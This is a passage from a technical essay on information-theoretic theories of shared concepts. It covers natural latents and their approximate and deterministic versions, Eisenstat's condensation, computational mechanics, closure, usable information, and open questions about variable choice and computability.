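Two long runs of flips of the same coin are independent given the coin's bias, so the mediation error is zero. But the second run still provides information about the bias that the first did not. Doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which provides half a bit of information however long the runs are. The bias of a six-sided die has five free parameters, each contributing half a bit, so the second run provides 2.5 bits. Under the strict definition, H(Λ|X₁) is infinite for both the coin and the die, because no finite run determines a real number exactly.

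The median of Carol's run has a redundancy error of only 0.058 bits, but it is a poor mediator. Two runs of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, and knowing which side came up more often accounts for less than one of those bits. Coarser and finer roundings fall between the exact bias and the median, such as which tenth of the range (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) contains the first run's share of heads. The figures below use a normal approximation and, for the exact bias, the weaker version of redundancy.

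| Latent for two runs of 1,000 flips | Redundancy errors, added together (bits) | Dependence left unexplained (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Share of heads, by tenths | 0.44 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Median | 0.058 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The conflicting claims were about different latents. The exact bias explains all the information the two runs share, but neither run fully reveals it. Either run nearly always reveals the median, which explains little of that information. None of the three latents has small errors throughout, so calling the bias an approximate natural latent is reasonable only when the errors are small compared with the information the runs share. For the coin, the errors do become small by that measure as the runs get longer, because each doubling of their length adds half a bit to the information they share.

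The same is true of temperature, which Wentworth and Lorell use as their standard example. Two samples of an ideal gas with 10²⁰ molecules each (a few cubic centimetres of ordinary air) would in principle determine the temperature to within about a ten-millionth of a degree. The temperature rounded to the nearest thousandth of a degree is almost perfectly redundant, yet it leaves unexplained more than 10 bits of agreement between the samples, which describe further digits of the temperature that nobody uses.

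Part of the translation guarantee survives when the conditions hold only approximately. In the bound H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red, the mediation error comes from Bob's latent and the redundancy errors come from Alice's, so Alice's latent does not have to explain any of the dependence between the two gas samples. If Bob's latent makes the samples fully independent, it must determine Alice's thermometer reading, no matter how much her reading leaves out.

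The bound's weak point is Bob's mediation error. If he also tracks temperature to the nearest thousandth of a degree, that error exceeds 10 bits, and the bound is no longer useful for a concept with fewer than 10 bits. His latent may well determine hers, but the theorem cannot show it. Real agents ignore nearly all of the fine detail in their surroundings, so they are more like this Bob than the one in the exact theorem.

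### The $500 question

The two versions of redundancy lead to two kinds of natural latent. A stochastic natural latent has small values of I(X₁;X₂ | Λ), I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ;X₁ | X₂). A deterministic one must also have small values of H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂). The exact bias of a coin is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one.

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents and promised only that one agent's latents could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. In the September version, they promise that one agent's latents are a function of the other's. They wrote that the stochastic version had added an "ugly and confusing caveat" to everything, but that they had kept it because they feared the strict condition would exclude too many real cases.

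They could have had both if every approximate stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one of similar quality. This is true in the exact case, by the double Markov property. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case. No one claimed the prize, and in August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025).

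Wentworth and Lorell began by redrawing the latent from its distribution given X₁ alone. This makes one redundancy condition exact, since X₂ adds no information about the new latent once X₁ is known, and it was supposed to keep the other errors small. They then moved to a Pareto-optimal latent, for which none of the three errors could fall without another rising. They argued that any two values of such a latent either give the same distribution for X₁ or never occur with the same value of X₁. Merging the values that give the same distribution would then leave a function of X₁.

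In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe trying to improve the constant in the proof and finding a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. One of the transformations was supposed to multiply the error by at most a small factor, but it could increase the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof. The theorems in their September paper still hold because they assume the strict condition from the start, but there is no longer any assurance that this assumption excludes nothing important.

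Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. They searched numerically for the best latents of each kind for many pairs of binary variables, and the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. For variables with three values, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few that they traced to failures of the search. For the bit that flips 10% of the time, the best deterministic latent is a copy of either bit, with a total error of 0.469 bits, whereas Wyner's hidden bit, which is stochastic, has a total error of 0.342 bits.

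They could not turn this evidence into a proof. A constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂ are always available as deterministic latents, with total errors of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁) respectively. For many pairs of binary variables, one of these three is close to the best possible, but a commenter pointed out that they are not enough for larger variables. Suppose two strings of 2,000 random bits have the same first half and independent second halves. Each of the three latents then has a total error of 1,000 bits, although the shared half is an exact natural latent.

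### A proof that nobody has written out in prose

Harwood and Gillen suggested in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two. A new proof, dated 11 August 2026, settled it. Lorell had spent about a month getting large language models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A note at the top of the withdrawn proof now links to the new one.

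The theorem states that there is a constant C with the following property. For any two variables with finitely many values and any latent V, some function Γ of the two variables satisfies

I(X₁;X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁;X₂ | V) + I(V;X₂ | X₁) + I(V;X₁ | X₂)].

The constant C does not depend on the distribution or on how many values the variables can take. It was 1,771 in the first version, and later contributions reduced it to 698 and then to 96. The smallest constant that works appears to be at least 1.948. Another Lean proof covers any finite number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number.

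The main risk with such a proof is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. There is good evidence that it doesn't here, because another researcher had separately formalized the conjecture before the proof appeared, and the proof established that version too, with a little code to bridge the differences. The older notes that describe the problem as open, including the one Wentworth and Lorell added to their paper's announcement, are therefore out of date for finite variables and this measure of error.

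The result extends the double Markov property, which is the case where the right-hand side is zero. It shows that as the error of the stochastic natural latent goes to zero, so does the error of a deterministic one, no matter how large the system is. But the constant is far too large for the bound to be useful in practice. For the bit that flips 10% of the time, the bound is 96 × 0.342, or about 33 bits, while the actual error is 0.469 bits.

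Adding the three errors together is also essential. No constant C guarantees a deterministic latent that explains at least as much of the dependence as the stochastic one and has redundancy errors at most C times as large. Take the same noisy bit and let V be a copy of X₁ with probability λ and a blank otherwise. V leaves (1 − λ) × 0.531 bits unexplained and has a total redundancy error of λ × 0.469 bits. A constant latent explains slightly less than V, so it doesn't qualify, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, which is 1/λ times V's. That factor is 100 if V copies X₁ 1% of the time, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. When the errors are added, the constant latent is acceptable because it explains only slightly less than V does.

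The theorem provides some deterministic latent, but it may not resemble the one Alice already uses. If her concept is the exact bias of a coin, the theorem's latent may be a rounded version that Bob's latent nearly determines, but this does not make the exact bias translatable.

### Agents who almost agree

All of these results assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) finds that if their predictions are only approximately the same, their natural latents can be completely different.

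Two models can have a small KL divergence even when the natural latent of one can't be computed from that of the other. For example, Alice and Bob each model two strings of a million bits. In scenario A, the first string is random and the second is an exact copy of it. In scenario B, the two strings are random and independent. Alice is almost certain of A but gives B a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob has these probabilities reversed. Each model gives every outcome at least about 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability the other gives it, so the KL divergence between them is at most about 50 bits in either direction, which is very little for a system of this size. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, while Bob's is a constant, which contains no information about the string.

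It is debatable whether this is a defect. Fifty bits is a small part of a million, but it is a large disagreement about which scenario is true. If Alice is right, Bob will see two identical strings and switch to her view at once. One reader of the post argued that small updates should sometimes change a person's concepts drastically, as when a short experiment decides between two theories of the brain. In *the discussion*, another reader doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would ever differ in the way the counterexample requires.

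A milder disagreement can also cause a large error, because information measures are averages, which a rare event can dominate. Suppose Bob is certain of B, while Alice gives A a probability of 1%. If B is true, her predictions are worse than his by only 0.0145 bits. But in her model the strings share about 10,000 bits on average, and a constant latent explains none of them. Standard continuity bounds for entropy imply that if two models differ by at most δ in the probability of any event, their errors for the same latent differ by at most roughly δ times the number of bits in the system, plus a small term. Slight disagreements therefore do little harm to natural latents in small systems, but in a system with a million bits the models must agree to much better than one part in a million for the same guarantee.

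Wentworth and Lorell's partial answer is to impose a stronger condition on the latent. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) shows that if a latent remains natural when the weights of a mixture change, it is natural for each component distribution. Testing only one set of weights is not enough, because errors in separate components can cancel. For example, if two coins always match in one component and always differ in the other, they are independent in an equal mixture, so a constant is an exact natural latent for that mixture. Changing the weights to 60/40 makes the coins dependent and reveals that the constant is a poor latent for both components.

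The motivating example was redness, which seems to be a natural latent for the parts of a marker and also for the parts of a car. The theorem was a step towards explaining what makes it the same property in both. In the example of the strings, Alice's latent fails the test because it is natural under her weights but not under Bob's. It is a full copy of the first string, which explains everything in either scenario, but in B none of it can be recovered from the second string.

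## Do other mathematical theories of concepts rest on the same tools?

Condensation and computational mechanics both use the same entropies and conditional independences as natural latents. A natural latent must be recoverable from every observed variable, but most concepts bear on only some of the things a person thinks about. Differential equations, for example, help with questions about fluids and animal populations but not with questions about French history. Condensation, a theory of concepts that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, deals with this partial sharing. Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues have developed since 1989, defines a system's states by the futures they predict.

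### Filing information by question

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains Eisenstat's theory with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a fixed list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched small. A notebook on differential equations tagged "fluids" and "populations" saves text when a visitor asks about both, because otherwise the clerk would fetch two notebooks containing the same material.

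In the formal version, the answers are variables X₁, …, Xₙ with a known joint distribution. Each set of questions A has a latent Y_A, which may be blank. All the latents whose labels include question i must together determine Xᵢ. The cost of asking a set of questions B is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose labels strictly contain A),

where the sum runs over every label A that shares a question with B. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a narrowly labelled notebook always fetches the more broadly labelled ones too. The notebook on fluids can therefore assume the one on differential equations.

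In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) works through a small case in which a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The table lists four ways to store the words and the number of bits each requires.

| Storage scheme | Word 1 (needs 2) | Words 1 and 2 (need 3) | Words 2 and 3 (need 3) | All three (need 4) |
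|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3, word 1 stored in full | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

By Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, no code can describe a random outcome in fewer bits, on average, than its entropy, so score(B) is never below the entropy H(X_B). The goal of ordinary compression is to reach this bound only for the complete data, as the single notebook does, while the goal of condensation is to reach it for every set of questions at once. Eisenstat calls a scheme perfect if it reaches the bound for every set, and only the last scheme in the table does.

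Real notebooks cannot always reach these bounds. A string in which each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.7 has an entropy of 0.881 bits per symbol, and a code can approach that figure by encoding long stretches together. But a notebook for a single symbol must contain at least one whole bit. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Gillen finds that when a simple version of condensation counts the lengths of actual strings, the best scheme either ignores the 0.7 probability or stores the symbols in batches, which means reading more bits to answer a question about a single symbol. Eisenstat's remedy, which Gillen reports, is to have the most broadly labelled notebook assign probabilities to the contents of the others, and to count the length of each of those notebooks as the negative logarithm of its probability.

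### When do two filing systems agree?

Perfection puts two strong conditions on the latents. First, the answer to any single question must determine every latent whose label includes that question, since those latents together contain no more information than the answer. Second, each latent must depend directly only on latents with broader labels.

Suppose Y and Z are two perfect schemes for the same questions. Let Y⁺_A stand for Y_A together with every latent in Y whose label contains A, and define Z⁺_A in the same way. Eisenstat's agreement theorem for perfect schemes is that Y⁺_A and Z⁺_A determine each other for every A. Individual latents need not match. In the last scheme of the table, the notebook for word 1 might record "cat" or only "the first of the two possible words". Each record determines the other once the topic is known.

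The theorem follows from repeatedly applying the fact that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose A contains questions 1 and 2. Since Y⁺_A is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, it is a function of the Z latents labelled with question 1 and also of those labelled with question 2. These two groups of latents are independent given the ones they share, so the shared latents determine Y⁺_A. If A also contains question 3, the same argument applies to the shared latents and those labelled with question 3. Repeating this for every question in A leaves only Z⁺_A.

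If every query in both schemes costs at most ε bits more than necessary, the error bound for approximate natural latents applies at each repetition. For a label with k questions, the total is

H(Y⁺_A | Z⁺_A) ≤ (2k − 1)·ε.

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.05 bits for a concept that covers three questions but 20 bits for one that covers a thousand. Eisenstat's general theorem limits the growth by letting one choose which latents of Z to use. Allowing some latents with slightly narrower labels than A reduces the number of repetitions needed. The remaining error comes from uncertainty about Y's latents given the chosen groups of answers, and from any dependence among Z's latents that the broader ones do not explain.

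The general theorem matters because even ordinary concepts can be far from perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and each question asks about one toss. The natural scheme files the bias under every question. It uses H(bias | the tosses asked about) more bits than necessary, which is 0.469 bits for one toss but only 0.003 bits for ten. The excess shrinks because any ten tosses almost always reveal the bias, which a single toss does not.

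In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) proposes conditions for such cases, called "almost perfect condensation". A scheme must have a limited number of latents. Given the broader latents, each latent must be recoverable from any group of answers that overlaps its label enough. The latents must also be nearly as independent as those in a perfect scheme. For two schemes that meet these conditions, the latents should match one to one if the labels in both schemes differ from one another by enough questions. Without that separation, a small set of latents in one scheme determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat describes these consequences informally, without proofs.

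A random walk shows why a one-to-one match may be too much to expect. One person might record the walker's position halfway through, then a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, and so on. Another might start with the position a third of the way through. Both schemes have exactly the right independences, because a random walk is a Markov chain, but their latents are positions at different moments. Each position in one scheme is nearly certain given a few positions in the other. Eisenstat would like a theorem that covers both this case and the magnet near its critical temperature, where the question is how two renormalization schemes for the same magnet are related.

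Kirchner tested the score on small language models, comparing features of their internal activity from three methods: sparse autoencoders, which find features that are rarely active; principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation; and random directions. On openings of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder's features scored best and the random ones worst. When the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier, principal component analysis scored best, because a few coarse yes/no splits describe a 50-way choice better than a few features that each detect one word. The results suggest that the score can be used to compare methods of extracting concepts, but Kirchner did not test whether two high-quality schemes agree.

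### The problem of existence returns

With only two questions, a perfect condensation exists exactly when an exact natural latent does. Suppose V, the latent filed under both questions, is a function of the two answers, and each answer is stored as efficiently as V allows. Then a visitor reads, on average, H(V|X₁) unnecessary bits when asking only question 1, H(V|X₂) when asking only question 2, and I(X₁;X₂|V) when asking both. The first two quantities are the redundancy errors of a natural latent, and the third is its mediation error. The noisy bit that flips 10% of the time has no exact natural latent, so it has no perfect condensation.

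Condensation does better than natural latents when different groups of variables share different information. If one coin controls lamps 1 and 2 and another controls lamps 3 and 4, the four lamps as a group have no exact natural latent, because no lamp reveals anything about the other pair. A perfect condensation assigns the first coin's result to lamps 1 and 2 and the second coin's result to lamps 3 and 4.

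Some dependent answers cannot be stored without waste, however the notebooks are arranged. Suppose the three questions are how each of two fair coins landed and whether they match. As before, no two answers share any information, but any two determine the third. With a separate notebook for each answer, a visitor who asks all three questions must read 3 bits, although the answers contain only 2. By the same inequalities as in the agreement theorem, the unnecessary bits read for the three single questions and for the joint query must add up to at least 1 in any scheme. If each coin is replaced by a string of a million tosses, this total is at least a million. Demski points out more generally that perfect condensation can be impossible even approximately, and attributes this to negative interaction information, where two variables share more information once a third is known.

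The same example shows that perfection depends on the list of questions. If visitors ask only about the two coins, two separate notebooks are perfect. If visitors also ask whether the coins match, perfection is lost, even though the coins have not changed and the new answer could already be computed from the old ones.

### Histories that predict the same future

Computational mechanics starts with a process that unfolds in time. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next:

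P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2).

Suppose a machine repeatedly tosses a fair coin and prints one 0 for heads or two 1s for tails. An observer sees only the digits. Every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length, so the observer's prediction of the next digit depends on how many 1s have appeared since the last 0.

| Recent digits | 1s since the last 0 | Probability that the next digit is 1 | Causal state |
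|---|---|---|---|
| …0 | 0 | 50% | Ready to toss |
| …01 | 1 | 100% | Halfway through a pair |
| …011 | 2 | 50% | Ready to toss |
| …0111 | 3 | 100% | Halfway through a pair |

The process has infinitely many histories but only two causal states. The machine is ready to toss two-thirds of the time, so the state has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Crutchfield and his colleagues call this entropy the statistical complexity of the process. It measures how much an observer must remember to predict as well as possible.

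No fixed number of recent digits is always enough to determine the state of this process. After ten 1s in a row, the observer still needs to know whether an even or an odd number of 1s came before them in the same run. An observer who starts watching at a random moment and sees only 1s gives the halfway state a probability that alternates between one-third and one-half. From the first 0 onward, the observer knows the state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies computational mechanics to one-dimensional spin models, describes such temporary conditions as transient causal states. The observer passes through them while synchronising with the process and never returns to them.

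Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states are minimal, unique and sufficient for predicting the future. For a known process, this part of the theory restates standard statistics, because P(future | history) is the usual minimal sufficient statistic when the history is the data and the future is the target. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, minimality means that any other way of grouping histories that predicts equally well only splits the causal states further, apart from histories with probability zero.

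Computational mechanics also describes how the statistic changes over time. The current state and the next digit together determine the next state, so the states form a Markov chain even though the digits do not. Together, the states and their transitions make a small machine that reproduces the process. Crutchfield and Karl Young took the idea from automata theory, where the Nerode equivalence groups strings that have the same possible continuations, and extended it to include how likely each continuation is. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes a spatial version in which each point has its own causal state, the minimal sufficient statistic for predicting that point's future.

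In the terms of natural latents, a causal state mediates between past and future and can be computed from the past. It can't always be recovered from the future, but it can be for the machine that prints pairs. An odd number of 1s before the next 0 means the machine is halfway through a pair, and an even number, including zero, means it is ready to toss. This machine's causal state is therefore an exact natural latent between past and future.

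The Ising chain with K = 1 gives the opposite result. Reading from left to right, the causal state is the last spin seen, because the next spin depends on nothing earlier. Remembering that spin takes 1 bit, but the left and right halves of the chain share only 0.473 bits, and the right half doesn't determine the last spin on the left. There is no exact natural latent. Someone reading from right to left stores the first spin of the right half instead. Both readers predict as well as possible, but the spins they store disagree 11.9% of the time.

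In general, past and future have an exact natural latent if and only if the causal state can be determined from the future as well as from the past. Causal states are defined without this requirement, so they exist even when an exact natural latent does not, but they also depend on the direction of prediction.

### Levels that predict themselves

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas et al., 2024) treats closure as the defining property of a higher level. A summary is closed if it can be used to predict its own future. The paper draws an analogy with software, which a programmer can predict and control without knowing what individual electrons are doing.

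Let X be a detailed process and let Z be a higher-level description computed from it at each moment. Z is informationally closed if the history of X adds nothing to predictions of Z that the history of Z does not already provide:

I(future of Z; history of X | history of Z) = 0.

A classic model of diffusion satisfies this condition. A hundred numbered balls lie in two urns, and at each step someone picks a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. If 60 balls are in the left urn, the count falls to 59 with probability 0.6 and rises to 61 with probability 0.4, whichever balls they are. Future counts can therefore be predicted as well from the current count as from a full list of which urn each ball is in. In the long run, the list has an entropy of 100 bits and the count about 4.4.

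Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure, which concerns interventions on the higher level, and computational closure, which uses causal states. A level is computationally closed if merging causal states of the detailed process produces the causal states of the higher level. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), they showed that informational and causal closure are equivalent and that both are stricter than computational closure.

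A process can be computationally closed without being informationally closed. One example is the display of a device that tosses a fair coin every second, stores the result inside, and shows it one second later. Past results on the display do not help to predict the next one, so the display has a single causal state. Merging all the states of the mechanism gives this state, so the display is computationally closed. It is not informationally closed, because someone who looks inside the device learns the next result with certainty.

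Closure can test a proposed level, but it doesn't select one. In the urn model, the number of balls in the left urn is closed, and so are the number of balls numbered 1 to 50 in that urn, the full list of positions, and a constant. Closed levels therefore always exist, but the definition doesn't guarantee an informative one much smaller than the system. For a Markov chain, closure is also similar to lumpability, a condition John Kemeny and Laurie Snell described in 1960. The newer work mainly adds the link between closure, intervention and causal states.

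### What each theory assumes and guarantees

| | Exact natural latent | Perfect condensation | Causal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given in advance | Probabilities and a division into observed variables | Probabilities and a list of questions | Probabilities and a division into past and future |
| Always exists? | No | No | Yes |
| Unique, up to relabelling? | Yes | Yes, if each latent is taken together with the broader ones | Yes, for one direction of prediction |

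All of the theories take their starting variables as given. Wentworth and Lorell give their two agents the same observables, and condensation gives its agents the same questions. Demski notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. Kirchner met this problem when he used word positions as the variables. In random passages from the web, no method beat separate storage by more than about 0.1 bits. He concluded that the shared concepts in ordinary text are not tied to fixed positions in a passage, not that such text lacks them. Causal states require less, but someone must still decide what to measure at each moment.

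Condensation also has a predecessor in information theory: with two questions, it has the same structure as Gray and Wyner's communication problem. In that case, a perfect scheme corresponds to a shared message that achieves both aims, like the colour of the cards. Condensation extends the problem by allowing a message for every group of receivers. By the standards applied to natural latents, its entropy bound is a restatement, and the agreement theorem for perfect schemes is a corollary. The general agreement theorem relies on standard inequalities, but it is better described as an extension because it compares whole systems of partly shared latents, while the older results on common information concern one variable shared by everyone.

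Causal states always exist, but they can be as detailed as the history. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, every possible number of heads leads to a different prediction, so there are n + 1 causal states after n tosses, and the number grows without limit. In condensation, every set of variables has a valid scheme, since one can store each answer separately, but the agreement theorem is useful only if some scheme has scores close to the minimum possible. Eisenstat's example of almost perfect condensation is a collection of biased dice in which each observation combines a few rolls. He calls it somewhat artificial and lists finding more realistic examples as open work.

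## Which claims do the borrowed tools leave without proof?

The theorems so far leave open whether small summaries exist, how many dimensions they have, and what happens in finite systems, but the borrowed mathematics can at least express those questions. Other parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis are harder to express this way. Once someone has divided the world into variables, entropy and mutual information depend only on the probability of each combination of values. They don't reflect how a mind stores information, how much computation it needs to use that information, or how it could have learned it.

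### Which variables?

Wentworth and Lorell require their two agents to agree on one way of splitting part of the world into X₁ and X₂, though the agents may disagree about other observations. Converting X₁ from metres to feet doesn't change the mutual information between X₁ and X₂, because mutual information doesn't depend on how values are labelled, but mixing the two variables can change it. Suppose the positions of two particles are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. The positions share 1.198 bits, but the midpoint and separation of the same particles are independent and share 0 bits, although they describe the same facts.

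Chan and colleagues used an example against resampling in which two particles lie at random on the same side of zero. The same change of variables, from the two positions to their midpoint and separation, removes both the redundant bit and the natural latent. The side of zero is an exact natural latent of the positions, but the midpoint and separation have no exact natural latent. They still share 0.443 bits of information, though not about the side of zero, because a midpoint near the end of the particles' range leaves room only for a small separation.

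Wentworth's answer relies on locality. An animal's senses would not scramble distant patches of space together, so the animal has no reason to use variables that mix them. He also argues that the description used within each patch does not matter, because recoding a patch leaves its information unchanged.

Erik Jenner, one of the review's three authors, was tentatively sceptical. He noted that physicists often describe a large cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, and that these variables depend on the positions of all the particles. He also pointed out that many small changes of variable, made in overlapping neighbourhoods, can combine into one that involves the whole system.

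The Ising chain illustrates his second point. Physicists sometimes record only the domain walls, which are the places where neighbouring spins disagree. Each entry in this record depends on just two adjacent spins. In the chain with K = 1, neighbouring spins share 0.473 bits, but the entries are independent of one another. In the two-dimensional magnet below its critical temperature, reversing every spin leaves all the walls where they were, so no patch of walls reveals the majority direction. Adding one reference spin makes the record complete, but distant patches of walls still don't reveal the majority direction, a bit that patches of spins carry at any distance.

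Wentworth could exclude domain walls by requiring the translation to be local in both directions, since a patch of spins determines the walls inside it but not the reverse. Some physicists who try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction use a similar rule, which allows any reversible change within a patch but not changes that mix patches. Requiring locality is sensible, but it is an assumption about physical space that none of the theorems includes.

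Locality also does not determine how large the parts should be. Any patch of a gear shows the gear's rotation, but a single atom in a dog does not show that it belongs to a dog, though a piece of tissue containing DNA does. Some concepts cannot be inferred from any single part. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, none of them individually carries information about the number three.

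Wentworth has called this an active topic. Requiring every small part to reveal the concept is too strict for most everyday concepts, but requiring only that the concept survive the loss of one part is too lax, because a dog is still recognisable with far more than one atom missing. He would like an intermediate condition, perhaps that most random samples of 2% of the parts are enough to reveal the concept. The simplest version of this condition is not sufficient for some codes. Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing scheme can split a number into 1,000 pieces so that any 20 reveal it and any 19 reveal nothing about it. Every 2% sample then reveals the number, but the number is a poor mediator, since anyone who knows it and 19 pieces can work out the other 981.

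### Two observers of one gas

Even after physics has fixed the variables, an observer records only some of them. Suppose a partition in a box separates half a mole of neon-20 from half a mole of neon-22 at the same temperature and pressure. For an observer whose instruments cannot tell the isotopes apart, removing the partition changes nothing. An observer with membranes that let only one isotope through could have used the mixing to extract up to 1.7 kilojoules of work at 300 kelvin. The two observers correctly assign different entropies to the same box, a point Edwin Jaynes made about mixed gases in general.

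The isotopes affect natural latents too. After mixing, every sizeable region of the box contains the same proportion of neon-22. If the second observer did not know this proportion in advance, then it is an approximate natural latent for that observer, but it does not appear in the first observer's variables.

Critics of convergence infer from such cases that what counts as a natural summary depends on the observer's scale and instruments. They add that physics may be a patchwork of theories, each suited to one scale, so gathering data from more scales need not lead to a single set of concepts. Wentworth holds that the abstractions of a gas are properties of the gas, and that its few lasting quantities are the right summary whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

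The neon box does not refute his argument, because the first observer could buy a mass spectrometer and learn about isotopes, just as someone who has never seen snow can learn what it is. But the argument then requires observers to have access to the same variables, and the translatability theorem assumes that they do.

### A latent that nobody can read

A one-way permutation f scrambles a random string R in a way that is reversible in principle. Computing f(R) from R is easy, but recovering R from f(R) would take impossibly long. Cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Because f is reversible, the mutual information I(R; f(R)) equals the entropy H(R), its largest possible value.

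Suppose two parcels carry the same random 2,000-bit code R and otherwise have nothing in common. Let f be a one-to-one function that no one can feasibly invert. R and f(R) are then both exact natural latents of the parcels. If Alice remembers R and Bob remembers f(R), the translatability theorem correctly implies that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but no one could carry out the translation. People who claim that minds share abstractions usually mean that translating between them is fairly easy, and information theory doesn't measure how easy a translation is to compute. Chan and colleagues raised this problem in their review, and Wentworth agreed entirely. He said in 2023 that the representation of abstractions had been his main work for the past month.

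Computer scientists had already proposed a possible repair. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a set V of allowed prediction rules, such as all linear models or all networks of a given design. Each rule f takes an observation x and returns probabilities for the target Y. The remaining uncertainty is the best average score that any allowed rule can achieve:

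H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y).

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the observation brings about:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y) is the best score without seeing X. The set V must let the observer ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, it equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose X is the result of flipping two fair coins and Y records whether they match. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose V contains only logistic regressions, which add up a weight for each coin and convert the total into a probability. No choice of weights beats guessing 50/50, so the usable information is 0 bits. If someone first computes whether the coins match and supplies the answer as an extra input, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

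Processing can therefore create usable information, violating the data processing inequality. In an example from Xu and colleagues, decrypting a message lets a reader predict things that the encrypted text already determined. Usable information also depends on direction. An observer limited to fast computations can get all 2,000 bits about f(R) from R, but almost none about R from f(R).

If V contains only the members of one exponential family, H_V(Y) is the highest entropy of any distribution whose averages of the family's statistics match those of Y. Wentworth expected to find the maximum-entropy form in the world, but here it results from restricting the observer to that family, whatever the true distribution of Y is.

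Usable information does not slot straight into the natural latent theorems, whose proofs rely on the data processing inequality and on the symmetry of mutual information. Part of the main theorem can nevertheless be rebuilt. Let R be a variable that one can easily compute from X₁ and also from X₂, and let q be the best allowed prediction of X₂ from Bob's latent Λ. Someone who also sees X₁ can compute R and rule out every value of X₂ that disagrees with it. This improves the score by −log q(R|Λ), where q(R|Λ) is the probability that q had already given to the true value of R. So

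average of −log q(R|Λ) ≤ I_V(X₁→X₂ | Λ).

The right-hand side is the usable information that X₁ adds once the observer has Λ. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses this conditional version. If X₁ adds nothing, Bob's prediction already identifies R. If Bob remembers only f(R), the first parcel still adds 2,000 usable bits about the second, so his latent is not a mediator in this sense. A computational version of mediation therefore excludes the case that is a problem for the original theorem.

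This derivation is not in Xu and colleagues' work, and it makes the strong assumption that V contains the improved prediction rule. Using that rule requires excluding values and rescaling the remaining probabilities, a kind of calculation that is #P-hard in general for large models. A real mind may therefore be able to use the original rule but not the improved one.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces a newer measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. The rest of the data looks random to that observer. The shortest description of the data that the observer has time to use consists of a model and the details the model leaves out, and epiplexity is the amount of information in the model. Such an observer may be unable to predict the state of a chaotic system far ahead but still learn how often each kind of state occurs.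 This resembles Wentworth's account of a gas, with the observer's computing power added. But epiplexity measures how much structure one observer extracts, so it does not show that two observers with different limits extract the same structure.

### Is the set of abstractions discrete?

The uniqueness theorem for natural latents identifies a latent only up to relabelling, so it does not prove that abstractions form a discrete set. If a gear's speed ω and temperature T together form a natural latent, then so do their product and ratio, since ω and T can be calculated from ωT and ω/T. Both pairs count as the same latent under the theorem, so it does not determine whether a mind will think in terms of speed and temperature or in terms of blends. An ideal gas has the same ambiguity, because any two of pressure, temperature and density determine the third.

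The programme has a partial answer for the gas. Suppose two cylinders of gas push against each other through a movable piston that blocks heat. Their pressures become equal, but their temperatures and densities can differ, so pressure alone is the natural latent between the cylinders. With a fixed metal wall instead, heat flows until their temperatures match, and temperature alone is the natural latent. Comparing many pairs of systems can therefore single out individual quantities, which studying one gas alone does not. No ordinary contact equalises the product of pressure and temperature. Nobody has proved that this method works for concepts in general, or that it would pick out only a few quantities.

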